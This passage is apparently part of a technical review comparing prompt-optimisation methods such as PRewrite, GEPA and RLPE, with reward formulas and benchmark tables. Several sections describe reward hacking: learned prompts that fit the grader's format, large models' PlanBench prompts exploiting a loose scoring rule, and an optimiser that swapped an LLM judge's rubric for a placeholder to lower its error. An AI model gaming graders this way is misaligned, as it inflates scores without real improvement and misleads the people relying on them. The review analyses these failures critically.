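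Kong and colleagues also list scores for AutoPrompt (65.7% on AG News and 75.0% on SST-2), RLPrompt (77.2% and 90.1%) and TEMPERA (81.3% and 92.0%). All are lower than PRewrite's, but they come from the TEMPERA paper, where the task model was RoBERTa-large. PRewrite's task model, PaLM 2-S, is far more capable. It beat all three methods on SST-2 with the initial prompt, before any rewriting, so most of PRewrite's lead there did not come from the search. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller task model may largely explain the lower scores.

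The earlier methods also had less training data. They used 16 examples per class, or 64 news stories for AG News, while PRewrite used 108,000. The TEMPERA figures are for the version that uses the same prompt for every input, which is closer to PRewrite's design. The full version scored 85.5% on AG News, slightly above PRewrite's 85.2%, with a much weaker model and far fewer examples. A fair test would run all the searches on one task model with the same data, although AutoPrompt and TEMPERA need access to the model's internals.

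### Four rewards for the same task

For Natural Questions, Kong and colleagues trained the prompt writer with four rewards and measured every result by exact match. They used PRewrite-I with PaLM 2-S and ran the same comparison on the two classification tasks.

| Reward during training | Natural Questions | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (draft instruction) | 24.1 | 76.9 | 96.3 |
| Exact match or accuracy | 29.3 | 84.5 | 96.5 |
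| Word-level F1 | 30.6 | 84.5 | 96.6 |
| Perplexity of the right answer | 12.7 | 60.1 | 95.8 |
| Perplexity + F1 | 32.3 | 84.2 | 96.5 |

Exact match and F1 both became standard through *SQuAD* (2016), a set of reading-comprehension questions. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $Q$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

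$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

When a question has several reference answers, a response's score is its highest score against any of them. The next table shows scores under both metrics for the question "Who is Harry Potter's father?", with "James Potter" as the reference.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter's father is James Potter | Yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| He is James Potter | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
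| James Potter | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Harry Potter | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sirius Black | No | 0 | 0 |

If the prompt writer finds an instruction that shortens the first answer to the second, F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so training can build on the change. Exact match stays at 0 until the answer contains only the name. This difference probably explains why training on F1 led to a higher exact-match score (30.6%) than training on exact match itself (29.3%), and Kong and colleagues give much the same reason. The lead is only about 47 of 3,610 questions, though, and exact match was still a usable reward here, because the draft prompt already got 24.1% of the answers exactly right. On the classification tasks, where most answers are a single word, the two metrics are nearly the same, and training on either gave similar results.

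F1 can give partial credit to wrong answers. In the table, the wrong answer "Harry Potter" scores as high as a correct full sentence, so F1 could in principle reward an instruction that leads the model to repeat names from the question.

Perplexity, which Deng and colleagues used to measure the fluency of prompts, here measures how unexpected the right answer is to the task model. For a reference answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

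$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, so the reward has to rise as perplexity falls. Training with this reward made the task model perform worse than it did with the draft instruction on all three datasets, and cut exact match on Natural Questions to about half. Kong and colleagues say only that perplexity has no direct link to the final metric, and they don't print the resulting instruction. The formula suggests two likely causes.

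First, the task model never has to write an answer. To compute perplexity, the program supplies the reference answer and reads off the probabilities of its tokens. An instruction can make "James Potter" quite probable even though another opening is more probable, or the model would continue for three more sentences after the name. In both cases, perplexity can be low even though exact match is 0.

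Perplexity also gives most weight to questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly. Raising a right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts its perplexity from 1,000 to 100, yet the model will almost certainly still give a wrong answer. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 may turn a wrong answer into a right one, but cuts perplexity only from 2.5 to 1.7. Unless the training program rescales these numbers, a few questions the model will almost certainly get wrong can outweigh hundreds where a better prompt might produce the right answer.

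The 12.7% doesn't rule out probability as a source of reward, because other ways of using the same probabilities work better, at least for training the model that gives the answers. *RLPR* (2025) found that a reward based on multiplying the token probabilities was unstable and too sensitive to synonyms, and used their average instead. If the two tokens of "James Potter" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, their normalised product is 0.09 and their average is 0.46, so one unlikely token lowers the reward less. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) got good success rates from log-probabilities, which also compress the extremes.

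Adding perplexity to F1 gave the best result on Natural Questions, 32.3%, which suggests that each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. If two instructions both lead to the wrong answer "Sirius Black", F1 is 0 for both. But if the right answer has a probability of 0.05 with the first and 0.30 with the second, perplexity gives the second a higher reward. F1 depends on what the task model writes, so an instruction that leads to rambling answers gets a lower reward. The combination did not improve results on the classification tasks.

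### Does partial credit usually work better?

Experiments that train the answering model itself give mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia and answer questions. After equal amounts of training, the model averaged 27.1% on exact match with the exact-match reward and 30.5% with the F1 reward. The exact-match reward came last with all three random seeds. The proposed reason is that the model learns from differences in score among five attempts at the same question, and early on, fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly. At a 5% match rate, all five attempts would score 0 at least 77% of the time, leaving no differences to learn from.

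Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the reverse with a 7-billion-parameter model. It reached 42.2% with exact match as the reward and 39.1% with F1. During F1 training, the model increasingly gave no answer, since no answer and a wrong answer both earned 0. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for failing to answer and another for failing to search raised the F1-trained model to 42.9%.

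A finer-grained reward can therefore help a search reach the reported metric, but it can also cause new failures. PRewrite's task model is frozen, so its training can't collapse in the same way. All-or-nothing scores may also be less of a problem for its writer, because each instruction applies to many questions and some of the answers will match.

### The 15-word rule

The draft instruction for Natural Questions was "Answer the question". With exact match as the reward, PRewrite-S expanded it into a paragraph of instructions to give a short, informative answer of no more than 15 words, without extraneous information. The rewritten prompt includes "Joe Biden" as an example answer to a question about the US president, and ends with an instruction not to write essays or add explanation.

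Nearly all of this concerns the form of the answer. The reference answers are short, and any correct answer in a full sentence scores 0, so an instruction to leave out the full sentence raises the score even if the model's answers are no more accurate. The 15-word limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because most 15-word answers would still fail. The two-word example and the ban on explanations probably raise the score more, although Kong and colleagues didn't test the parts separately.

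They also didn't have people grade the answers, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 24.1% to 30.2% reflects better answers. Results on a sample of 301 questions from the same test set suggest that changes in the form of the answers can account for most of such a gain. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared exact match with human judgement for InstructGPT. With no solved examples in the prompt, it scored 12.6% by exact match, but people judged 71.4% of its answers correct. With 64 solved examples, exact match rose by 21.3 points to 33.9%, while the share people judged correct rose by only 4.4 points to 75.8%.

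The opposite effect also occurs. In *SanSi* (2026), training with one reward made a model's answers about twice as long. Exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, but the share that a more lenient grader marked correct hardly changed, going from 37.0% to 37.5%.

The rule is a mild case of adapting to the grader, because it only recovers credit for right answers that exact match had marked wrong. But the higher score probably doesn't mean that the model now knows more or reasons better.

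Some users would want the rule anyway. A person filling in a spreadsheet or using a voice assistant usually needs only the name. Short answers also leave less room for made-up claims. Kamalloo and colleagues found unsupported claims in 47 of 86 wrong answers that InstructGPT gave without solved examples. These answers tended to be long and to include information nobody had asked for.

The rule makes answers to other questions worse. One question in that sample asked for the corporate tax rate in Great Britain, which depends on the year and can vary with a company's profits. A useful answer would say so, but the learned instruction discourages that qualification and exact-match scoring would penalise it. An answer that follows the instruction also can't cite a source or admit doubt. The instruction's example is out of date too, and could lead the model to give the wrong name when someone asks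 who the president is now.

Long reference texts can produce the opposite habit. In the personalised-writing project, Li and colleagues rewarded overlap with what the user had written, and the emails in their data averaged more than 3,600 characters. The rewriter replaced almost every user's style description with the same sentence, which begins by calling the author "thorough". The team read this as a hint to write at length. The rewriter had evidently learned more about the emails in the dataset than about each person's style.

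PRewrite's rule is at least visible, so a user who wants explanations can delete the sentence that forbids them. But the edited instruction would probably score lower on exact match, and another search with the same reward would likely add a similar rule again.

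## RLPE and GEPA: writing prompts from a model's recorded mistakes

PRewrite's prompt writer learns from scores without seeing the answers that were scored. Two newer methods read some of the wrong answers before revising the prompt, as a person normally would. GEPA has an existing language model do this, without training any weights. RLPE uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to do it. Each method has beaten the other on some benchmarks, partly because they start with different amounts of information about the task.

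### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, can improve a single prompt or a system that calls a language model several times with different prompts. One round works like this:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and runs the system on three training examples.
2. It records the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any explanation the grader can provide, such as a compiler's error message.
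3. A language model reads the prompt and this record, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same three examples and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, the revision joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

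One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once, summarises what it found and then searches again. The starting prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA's final version added advice that it could hardly have derived from a score alone. It explained that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

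### Keeping prompts that win on different examples

A search that always revises its best prompt can get stuck when none of the revisions improve it. GEPA instead keeps a Pareto set, which contains the prompts that get the top score on at least one validation example, except any that another prompt makes redundant.

Suppose three prompts have these results on four questions, where 1 is a right answer.

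| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. It keeps C despite its low average, because only C solved the fourth question. A has a top score on three questions and C on one, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. Later prompts can then keep whatever was useful in C's wording.

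On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

*TextGrad* (2024) also uses written criticism. A language model passes the criticism back through the steps of a system, much as ordinary training passes back gradients. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues on GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad averaged 59.1% over six tasks, compared with 65.2% for GEPA and 53.0% for the starting prompts.

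### What GEPA's win over reinforcement learning compares

The subtitle of the GEPA paper says that reflective prompt evolution "can outperform reinforcement learning". The reinforcement learning in that comparison, a method called GRPO, trained the weights of the task model, Qwen3 8B, and did not write prompts. So the results compare changing a prompt with changing a model, and don't show how GEPA would do against PRewrite or RLPE.

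The table gives test scores in percent. A run is one attempt by the system at one example, including attempts that GEPA used for validation.

| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 runs | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
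| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outscores GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer runs, but most of its lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On those two tasks, GEPA's feedback listed the articles the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a number. Part of GEPA's advantage may therefore come from richer feedback rather than from changing prompts instead of weights. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA's lead is about one question in 123. GRPO's lead on AIME is also uncertain, because the test has only 30 problems, each run five times.

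The GRPO runs also used LoRA, a technique that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. When Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, GEPA's advantage was similar.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search with the reward reversed, looking for additions to the prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer.

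### RLPE: training a small model to read the mistakes

GEPA depends on how well an existing model can diagnose mistakes. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) instead trains a model to do this. Its prompt writer is Qwen3.5-9B, and its task model is gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort.

The writer receives ten of the task model's attempts, each with the question, the model's reasoning and reply, whether the reply was right, and the correct answer. It writes one prompt based on these attempts, and the task model uses that prompt for every question in the benchmark. In training, the reward is the task model's accuracy with the new prompt on the same ten questions. If the prompt is in the wrong format, the reward is −0.1 and the task model isn't run.

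The writer therefore receives the correct answers to the questions that determine its reward. It could in principle raise its reward by copying those answers into the prompt. The published scores can't come from such copying, because Singhal and colleagues measured them on separate questions.

For a set of hard reasoning problems, the writer produced one prompt that forbids words such as "probably" and "maybe", requires every step of a calculation, and tells the model to assume that every problem is solvable. These instructions may well discourage the task model from giving up early. But the grader checks only the final answer, so it can't penalise false confidence, even though a user might want to know when the model is guessing.

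### From accuracies to updates

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. PRewrite's method, PPO, needs an estimate of how good a result to expect, which usually comes from a second trained network. GRPO instead compares each result with the others in its group, using the same conversion as RLPrompt's z-score. For RLPE, the writer produces eight prompts from the same ten attempts. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of prompt $i$, as *Part I* (2025) sets it out, is

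$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For example, a smaller group of four prompts with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.112.

| Accuracy | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.15 | −1.34 |
| 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | +1.34 |

Training makes the tokens of the last two prompts more probable and those of the first two less probable. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the values depend on how a program computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four under the square root would give ±0.39 and ±1.16.

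Each prompt is scored on ten questions, so accuracies of 0.4 and 0.5 differ by one right answer, and many of the differences in score are luck. But training averages over 12,800 prompts. It takes 9 to 14 hours on five high-end graphics processors.

PRewrite used a KL penalty to keep its prompts close to normal English. RLPE sets that penalty to zero, but its sample prompt was still fluent, apparently because training started from a capable model and lasted only 50 steps.

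### What other trained writers see

Two earlier methods also used GRPO to train a prompt writer, but neither showed it the task model's attempts.

In *PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025), the model that writes prompts sees a base prompt and reasons about how to improve it. It needs a new training run for each task. On film reviews, it began to invent worked examples late in training, although the reward had no term for including them. Over seven classification datasets, PRL averaged 82.1%, compared with 81.1% for the best evolutionary method and 78.3% for the better of two sets of human-written prompts. Without the final step of sampling many prompts and keeping the best on a validation set, PRL averaged 79.5%, so this step accounted for most of its gain over the human-written prompts. The experiments did not include GEPA.

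In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write instructions for new tasks without being retrained for each one. Given labelled examples, such as posts with their correct categories, the model writes an instruction in one pass. They trained it on 3,430 classification datasets and tested it on 90 others. When Llama-3.1-8B both wrote the instructions and performed the tasks, instructions based on 20 examples each gave an F1 score of 0.433, averaged over classes and datasets. Putting 100 examples directly in the prompt gave 0.430 and used nearly 13 times as many tokens.

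| Method | What the writer sees | What its training covers |
|---|---|---|
| PRewrite | A draft instruction | One task |
| PRL | A base prompt | One task |
| Prompt-MII | Labelled examples | 3,430 datasets |
| RLPE | Ten graded attempts | One benchmark |
| GEPA | Graded attempts with written feedback, over many rounds | No training |

Prompt-MII also beat GEPA, scoring 0.405 against 0.299 for Llama when both had 100 examples. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such small models may be too weak to learn from their own mistakes. But GEPA worked well in its original tests with Qwen3 8B, a newer model of about the same size. GEPA's smaller budget is a more likely cause, since it made only 150 model calls here, compared with at least 1,839 runs in the original tests. Prompt-MII has the advantage of needing only one call for a new task, after a large initial training run.

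A model trained to write prompts can also run on every request. In *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), small models rewrite each user's image description before it reaches an image generator. Training narrowed their gap to large commercial rewriters from 9% to 3% or less. Rewriting each request suits cases where every request needs different details, but it adds a model call each time. RLPE avoids that extra call.

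### RLPE's scores

Singhal and colleagues trained separate writers for Enigmata (puzzles), BBEH (hard reasoning problems) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). They used JustLogic, a set of deduction problems, only for testing. They also gave two much larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same instructions and the same ten attempts. GEPA and TextGrad used GPT-5.6 Sol to revise their prompts.

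The table shows the task model's accuracy in percent.

| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Untrained 9B writer | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0–54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| TextGrad | Below RLPE | Below RLPE | 51.5 | 58.4 |
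| GEPA | Below RLPE | Below RLPE | 50.8 | 65.5 |

Training helped, since RLPE beats the untrained writer in every comparison. Its wins over the two large models on Enigmata and BBEH are less surprising, because RLPE's writer had been trained on about 1,000 questions from each benchmark, while the large models had only ten attempts to work from. On JustLogic, which no writer had been trained on, GPT-5.6 Sol beat all three RLPE writers by at least 5 points.

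GEPA's lead on JustLogic should be discounted, because GEPA searched 4,900 JustLogic questions and used another 490 to choose its final prompt, while the benchmark was new to RLPE. The comparison is fairer on Enigmata and BBEH, where both methods had the same training questions. RLPE scored higher on both benchmarks, even though GEPA had the advantage of returning the prompt that did best in validation, while RLPE's score is the average of ten prompts.

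So a 9B model trained to write prompts for a benchmark can beat a search driven by a much larger model on that benchmark. On this evidence, GEPA is the better choice for a new task with plenty of labelled questions.

RLPE was trained on a version of PlanBench that accepts any valid plan, but the final test accepted only the shortest plans. Singhal and colleagues made the switch after training, when they discovered that many of the large models' prompts exploited the looser rule. These prompts told the task model to put every block on the table and rebuild from there, and one included the line "extra moves cost nothing". Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts scored 23.0 points lower, Claude's 20.3 and RLPE's 15.9. Claude's prompts scored highest under both rules.

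### Revising prompts and changing task models

Singhal and colleagues also asked each writer to revise ten prompts that the untrained 9B model had written. On Enigmata, RLPE's revisions gained 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol's and 2.0 for Claude's. On BBEH, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.7, 4.4 and 4.2 points respectively.

RLPE had never trained on revision, and the paper treats its success at revising prompts as a new ability. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that RLPE was largely replacing the old prompt with the kind it would have written anyway. Adding 9.6 points to the untrained writer's 40.3% gives 49.9%, slightly below the 51.6% that RLPE reached when writing prompts from scratch. When RLPE and the large models revised their own prompts, they gained less than 3 points on every benchmark.

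The Enigmata writer then wrote prompts for five task models it hadn't trained with, using ten attempts by each model. This tests the writer's skill with new models, whereas RLPrompt's transfer tests reused finished prompts.

| Task model | Average change | Best of ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 | +8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 | – |
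| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 | +2.8 |

The only large average gain is on a bigger model from the same family as the original task model. On three of the other four models, a typical prompt from the writer did worse than the baseline. The best-of-ten figures are optimistic because the best prompt was chosen by its test score. Anyone using the writer with another model family would need to test several prompts on separate questions and keep the baseline if none beats it.

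### What RLPE needs

RLPE needs a program that can grade answers, because training produces so many of them. All four benchmarks have such a program. Singhal and colleagues haven't yet tested open-ended tasks, where a person or an LLM judge would have to grade the answers.

They also chose benchmarks on which the task model improves by roughly 10 points or more when it reasons for longer. Their prompts may work partly by making the model reason for longer, since the reward doesn't penalize extra tokens. A user could get some of the same benefit by raising the model's reasoning setting.

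The training questions also had to be ones where changing the prompt changed the score, because the writer learns nothing from a group of prompts that all score the same. *p1* (2026) likewise found that the success of reinforcement learning for prompts depends on how the rewards vary, and that training on a well-chosen subset of questions improves it.

To select questions, Singhal and colleagues collected strong and weak prompts from earlier experiments and ran each question five or six times with each group. They kept a question only if the strong prompts got it right more often, which removed up to half of the training data on some benchmarks. The filter is rough because a question can pass by chance. If the task model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly whatever the prompt, the strong group will still come out ahead about 38% of the time with five runs per group. The filter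 also requires someone to have already found some good prompts. The test questions were unfiltered, so the filter didn't make the reported scores easier to achieve.

### How GEPA does in other people's hands

Several studies from 2026 tested GEPA independently, and its gains varied widely. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran it on two newer models, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the revisions. On 250 competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. They attribute the DeepSeek gain mainly to the form of the answers. The new prompt asked for exact values instead of decimals, for example, so answers that had narrowly missed the expected form now matched it.

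On HotpotQA, GEPA gained nothing with either model, although it had gained 20 points in the original paper. In the original test, the system had to search for articles, and GEPA's feedback named the ones the system had missed. Giummarra and colleagues instead gave the model ten paragraphs that included the ones needed to answer the question, and a one-line prompt already scored about 82% on word-level F1.

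They also estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce. If none of $k$ candidate prompts is really better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear to lead on $n$ validation questions by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score differences between two prompts on single questions. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, $\sigma$ was 18.1 points, with 9 candidates and 100 questions, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt led by only 1.3 points in validation, and the lead vanished on the test questions. For the maths problems, the formula gives 3.4 points. The lead there was 6.0 and it held up. The formula treats the candidates as independent, which they aren't, so Giummarra and colleagues use it only as a rough guide.

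With a small budget, GEPA often returns the prompt it started with. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with 250 calls returned the original five-word prompt, compared with 5% of runs with 1,000 calls. The paper's own method, BudgetAPO, scored 71.6% with 250 calls, while GEPA scored 71.9% with 1,000.

GEPA can also fail with a large budget. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human advisers did. After about 8,000 scored answers, GEPA had not improved on the original prompt. Each score depended on agreement with one person's reply, which may have given the reviser little information about what to fix.

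Chance also affects comparisons between optimisers. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) tested GEPA's optional step of combining two prompts, and found that results varied by several points between random seeds even without that step. GEPA's 4-point lead over RLPE on PlanBench could therefore be due to chance, but its 11-point lead on JustLogic is less likely to be.

Simpler search methods can compete with GEPA. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Chang and Chen in which one such method, Naive Prompt Optimization, got competitive results, and training weights with GRPO had an advantage only on some tasks. *PrefPO* (2026) presents an earlier method from the RLPE team that revises prompts by comparing pairs of outputs. It led on four of nine tasks, while the older optimiser MIPROv2 led on three and GEPA on two.

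### Long prompts and combined training

GEPA instructs the reviser to find "all niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples and put it in the prompt. This is useful when new questions need the same facts, but it can fill the prompt with details of the training examples. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that works in a computer terminal, in two phases with different tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and most of it consisted of lessons named after individual tasks. Some of these lessons appeared to contain details of the first tasks, and the prompt made the agent worse at later tasks.

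Longer prompts also take more compute to run. In the maths test with Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA's prompt shortened the model's output, but the prompt was so long that total tokens per answer rose by 63%.

Prompt search and weight training can also work together. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained a model's weights on a hard version of HoVer and ran GEPA at intervals during the training. Accuracy reached 22.9%, compared with 18.7% when GEPA ran only once, before training. Giving that single run the same budget as all the interval runs combined produced 18.5%, so the timing mattered more than the amount of search. The trained model also did best with the prompt developed alongside it. A prompt optimised for the original model lowered its accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%.

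## When prompt search exploits a faulty grader

Tasks such as contract review, unlike RLPE's benchmarks, have no program that can check the answers. Companies therefore often use an LLM judge to grade them, and the judge's mistakes affect which prompt the search keeps. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways grading failed during months of prompt searches on contracts, compliance rules and code. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) deliberately built flawed rewards and checked whether the winning prompts described the flaws.

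### Intended reward and proxy reward

Let $z$ be a prompt, $x$ an input and $y$ the task model's output. The intended reward $R(x, y)$ is how good the output really is, and the proxy reward $\hat{R}(x, y)$ is the score the grader gives it. Averaging each over many inputs and outputs gives two numbers for the prompt:

$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)], \qquad \hat{J}(z) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x, y)]$$

The search raises $\hat{J}$, while the user wants a high $J$. In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi gives this sign of trouble, where $z_t$ is the prompt after step $t$:

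$$\hat{J}(z_{t+1}) > \hat{J}(z_t) \quad \text{while} \quad J(z_{t+1}) < J(z_t)$$

An exploit can also raise $\hat{J}$ without changing $J$, in which case the higher score reflects no real improvement. Nobody can observe $J$ directly, so in practice people estimate it with a second measurement that the search doesn't use, such as an expert's review or separately written tests. That measurement can be wrong too.

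Grading errors mislead prompt search when they favour some outputs over others. If a judge overrates long answers, for example, an instruction to elaborate will raise the score whether or not the answers get better. A judge that gives every answer exactly ten points too many does no harm, because it still ranks the prompts correctly and the search picks the right one.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of optimising a score that leaves out part of the objective. Wahi disagrees, because a score can leave out much of the objective and still rank outputs correctly. Whether a search goes wrong then depends on its ability to reach outputs that the grader overrates.

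### Why a small change of prompt can be enough

With a faulty grader, prompt search does not always do less damage than retraining, even though a new prompt seems to change a model less. In Wahi's counterexample, a model gives each of three outputs equally often. All three are worthless, but the grader wrongly gives the second one a score of 1. The table compares two possible changes to the model, using KL divergence to measure how far each one moves its outputs from where they started.

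| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Large change | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Small change | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

A search would keep the small change because it moves the model towards the overrated output. It would reject the large change, which moves the model about 20 times as far but away from that output.

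Distance does limit how much damage is possible. Let $d$ be the KL divergence from the starting outputs, and let $M$ be the difference between the grader's highest and lowest possible error. Then the gap $\hat{J} - J$ can't change by more than

$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

Here $M$ is 1, so the small change could widen the gap by at most 0.082, and it widens it by 0.067. The large change could widen the gap by up to 0.374, but it shrinks it instead. A tight limit on $d$ therefore prevents the gap from widening much, though the gap won't necessarily widen when the limit is loose.

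Wahi's other example shows why the location of the error matters. A model has five possible outputs, and two graders make different mistakes.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

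Grader A overrates two rare outputs, while grader B overrates a worthless output that the model already gives half the time. Wahi imitated prompt search by allowing only a restricted set of changes to the output probabilities and picking the change with the highest score. With grader A, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 and true quality rose from 0.31 to 0.60. With grader B, the average score rose from 0.75 to 0.87, but true quality fell from 0.31 to 0.04 because the model now gave the worthless output 92% of the time.

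With grader A, a more flexible method, meant to resemble weight training, did worse than the restricted one. It first raised true quality to 0.67, then cut it to 0.40 as it put more weight on the rare outputs that the grader overrated. So a restricted search can be safer when the grader misjudges rare outputs, but it offers little protection when the grader misjudges common ones. These results are calculated from invented probabilities, so they prove that such cases are possible but don't show how often they occur with real models.

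Many teams limit how many edits a search may make to a prompt. That keeps the text easy to review, but it doesn't limit $d$. A single edit can replace a whole block of text, and one added line can change every answer while a page of additions may change hardly any. PRewrite's KL penalty doesn't limit $d$ either, because it compares the instructions the prompt writer produces, not the task model's answers. To use the formula, a team would have to measure how much the answers shift.

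### A placeholder that beat the rubric

One of Wahi's searches tried to improve an LLM judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the search kept whichever version came closest to the human ratings. It measured closeness by the mean absolute error over $N$ ratings, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the judge's rating and $y_i$ the human one:

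$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose without ratings. The scoring program found no ratings, so it silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search selected the placeholder prompt as its best.

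Some made-up ratings show how a constant can beat an honest judge.

| Codebase | Human rating | Judge's rating | Judge's error | Error of a constant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The judge rates too high, but it never ranks a worse codebase above a better one. Subtracting 1 from all its ratings would cut the error to 0.2. The constant has a lower error than the uncorrected judge, even though it contains no information about the code. Wahi's real judge also rated too high, giving mostly 4s and 5s while the human ratings were closer to 3.

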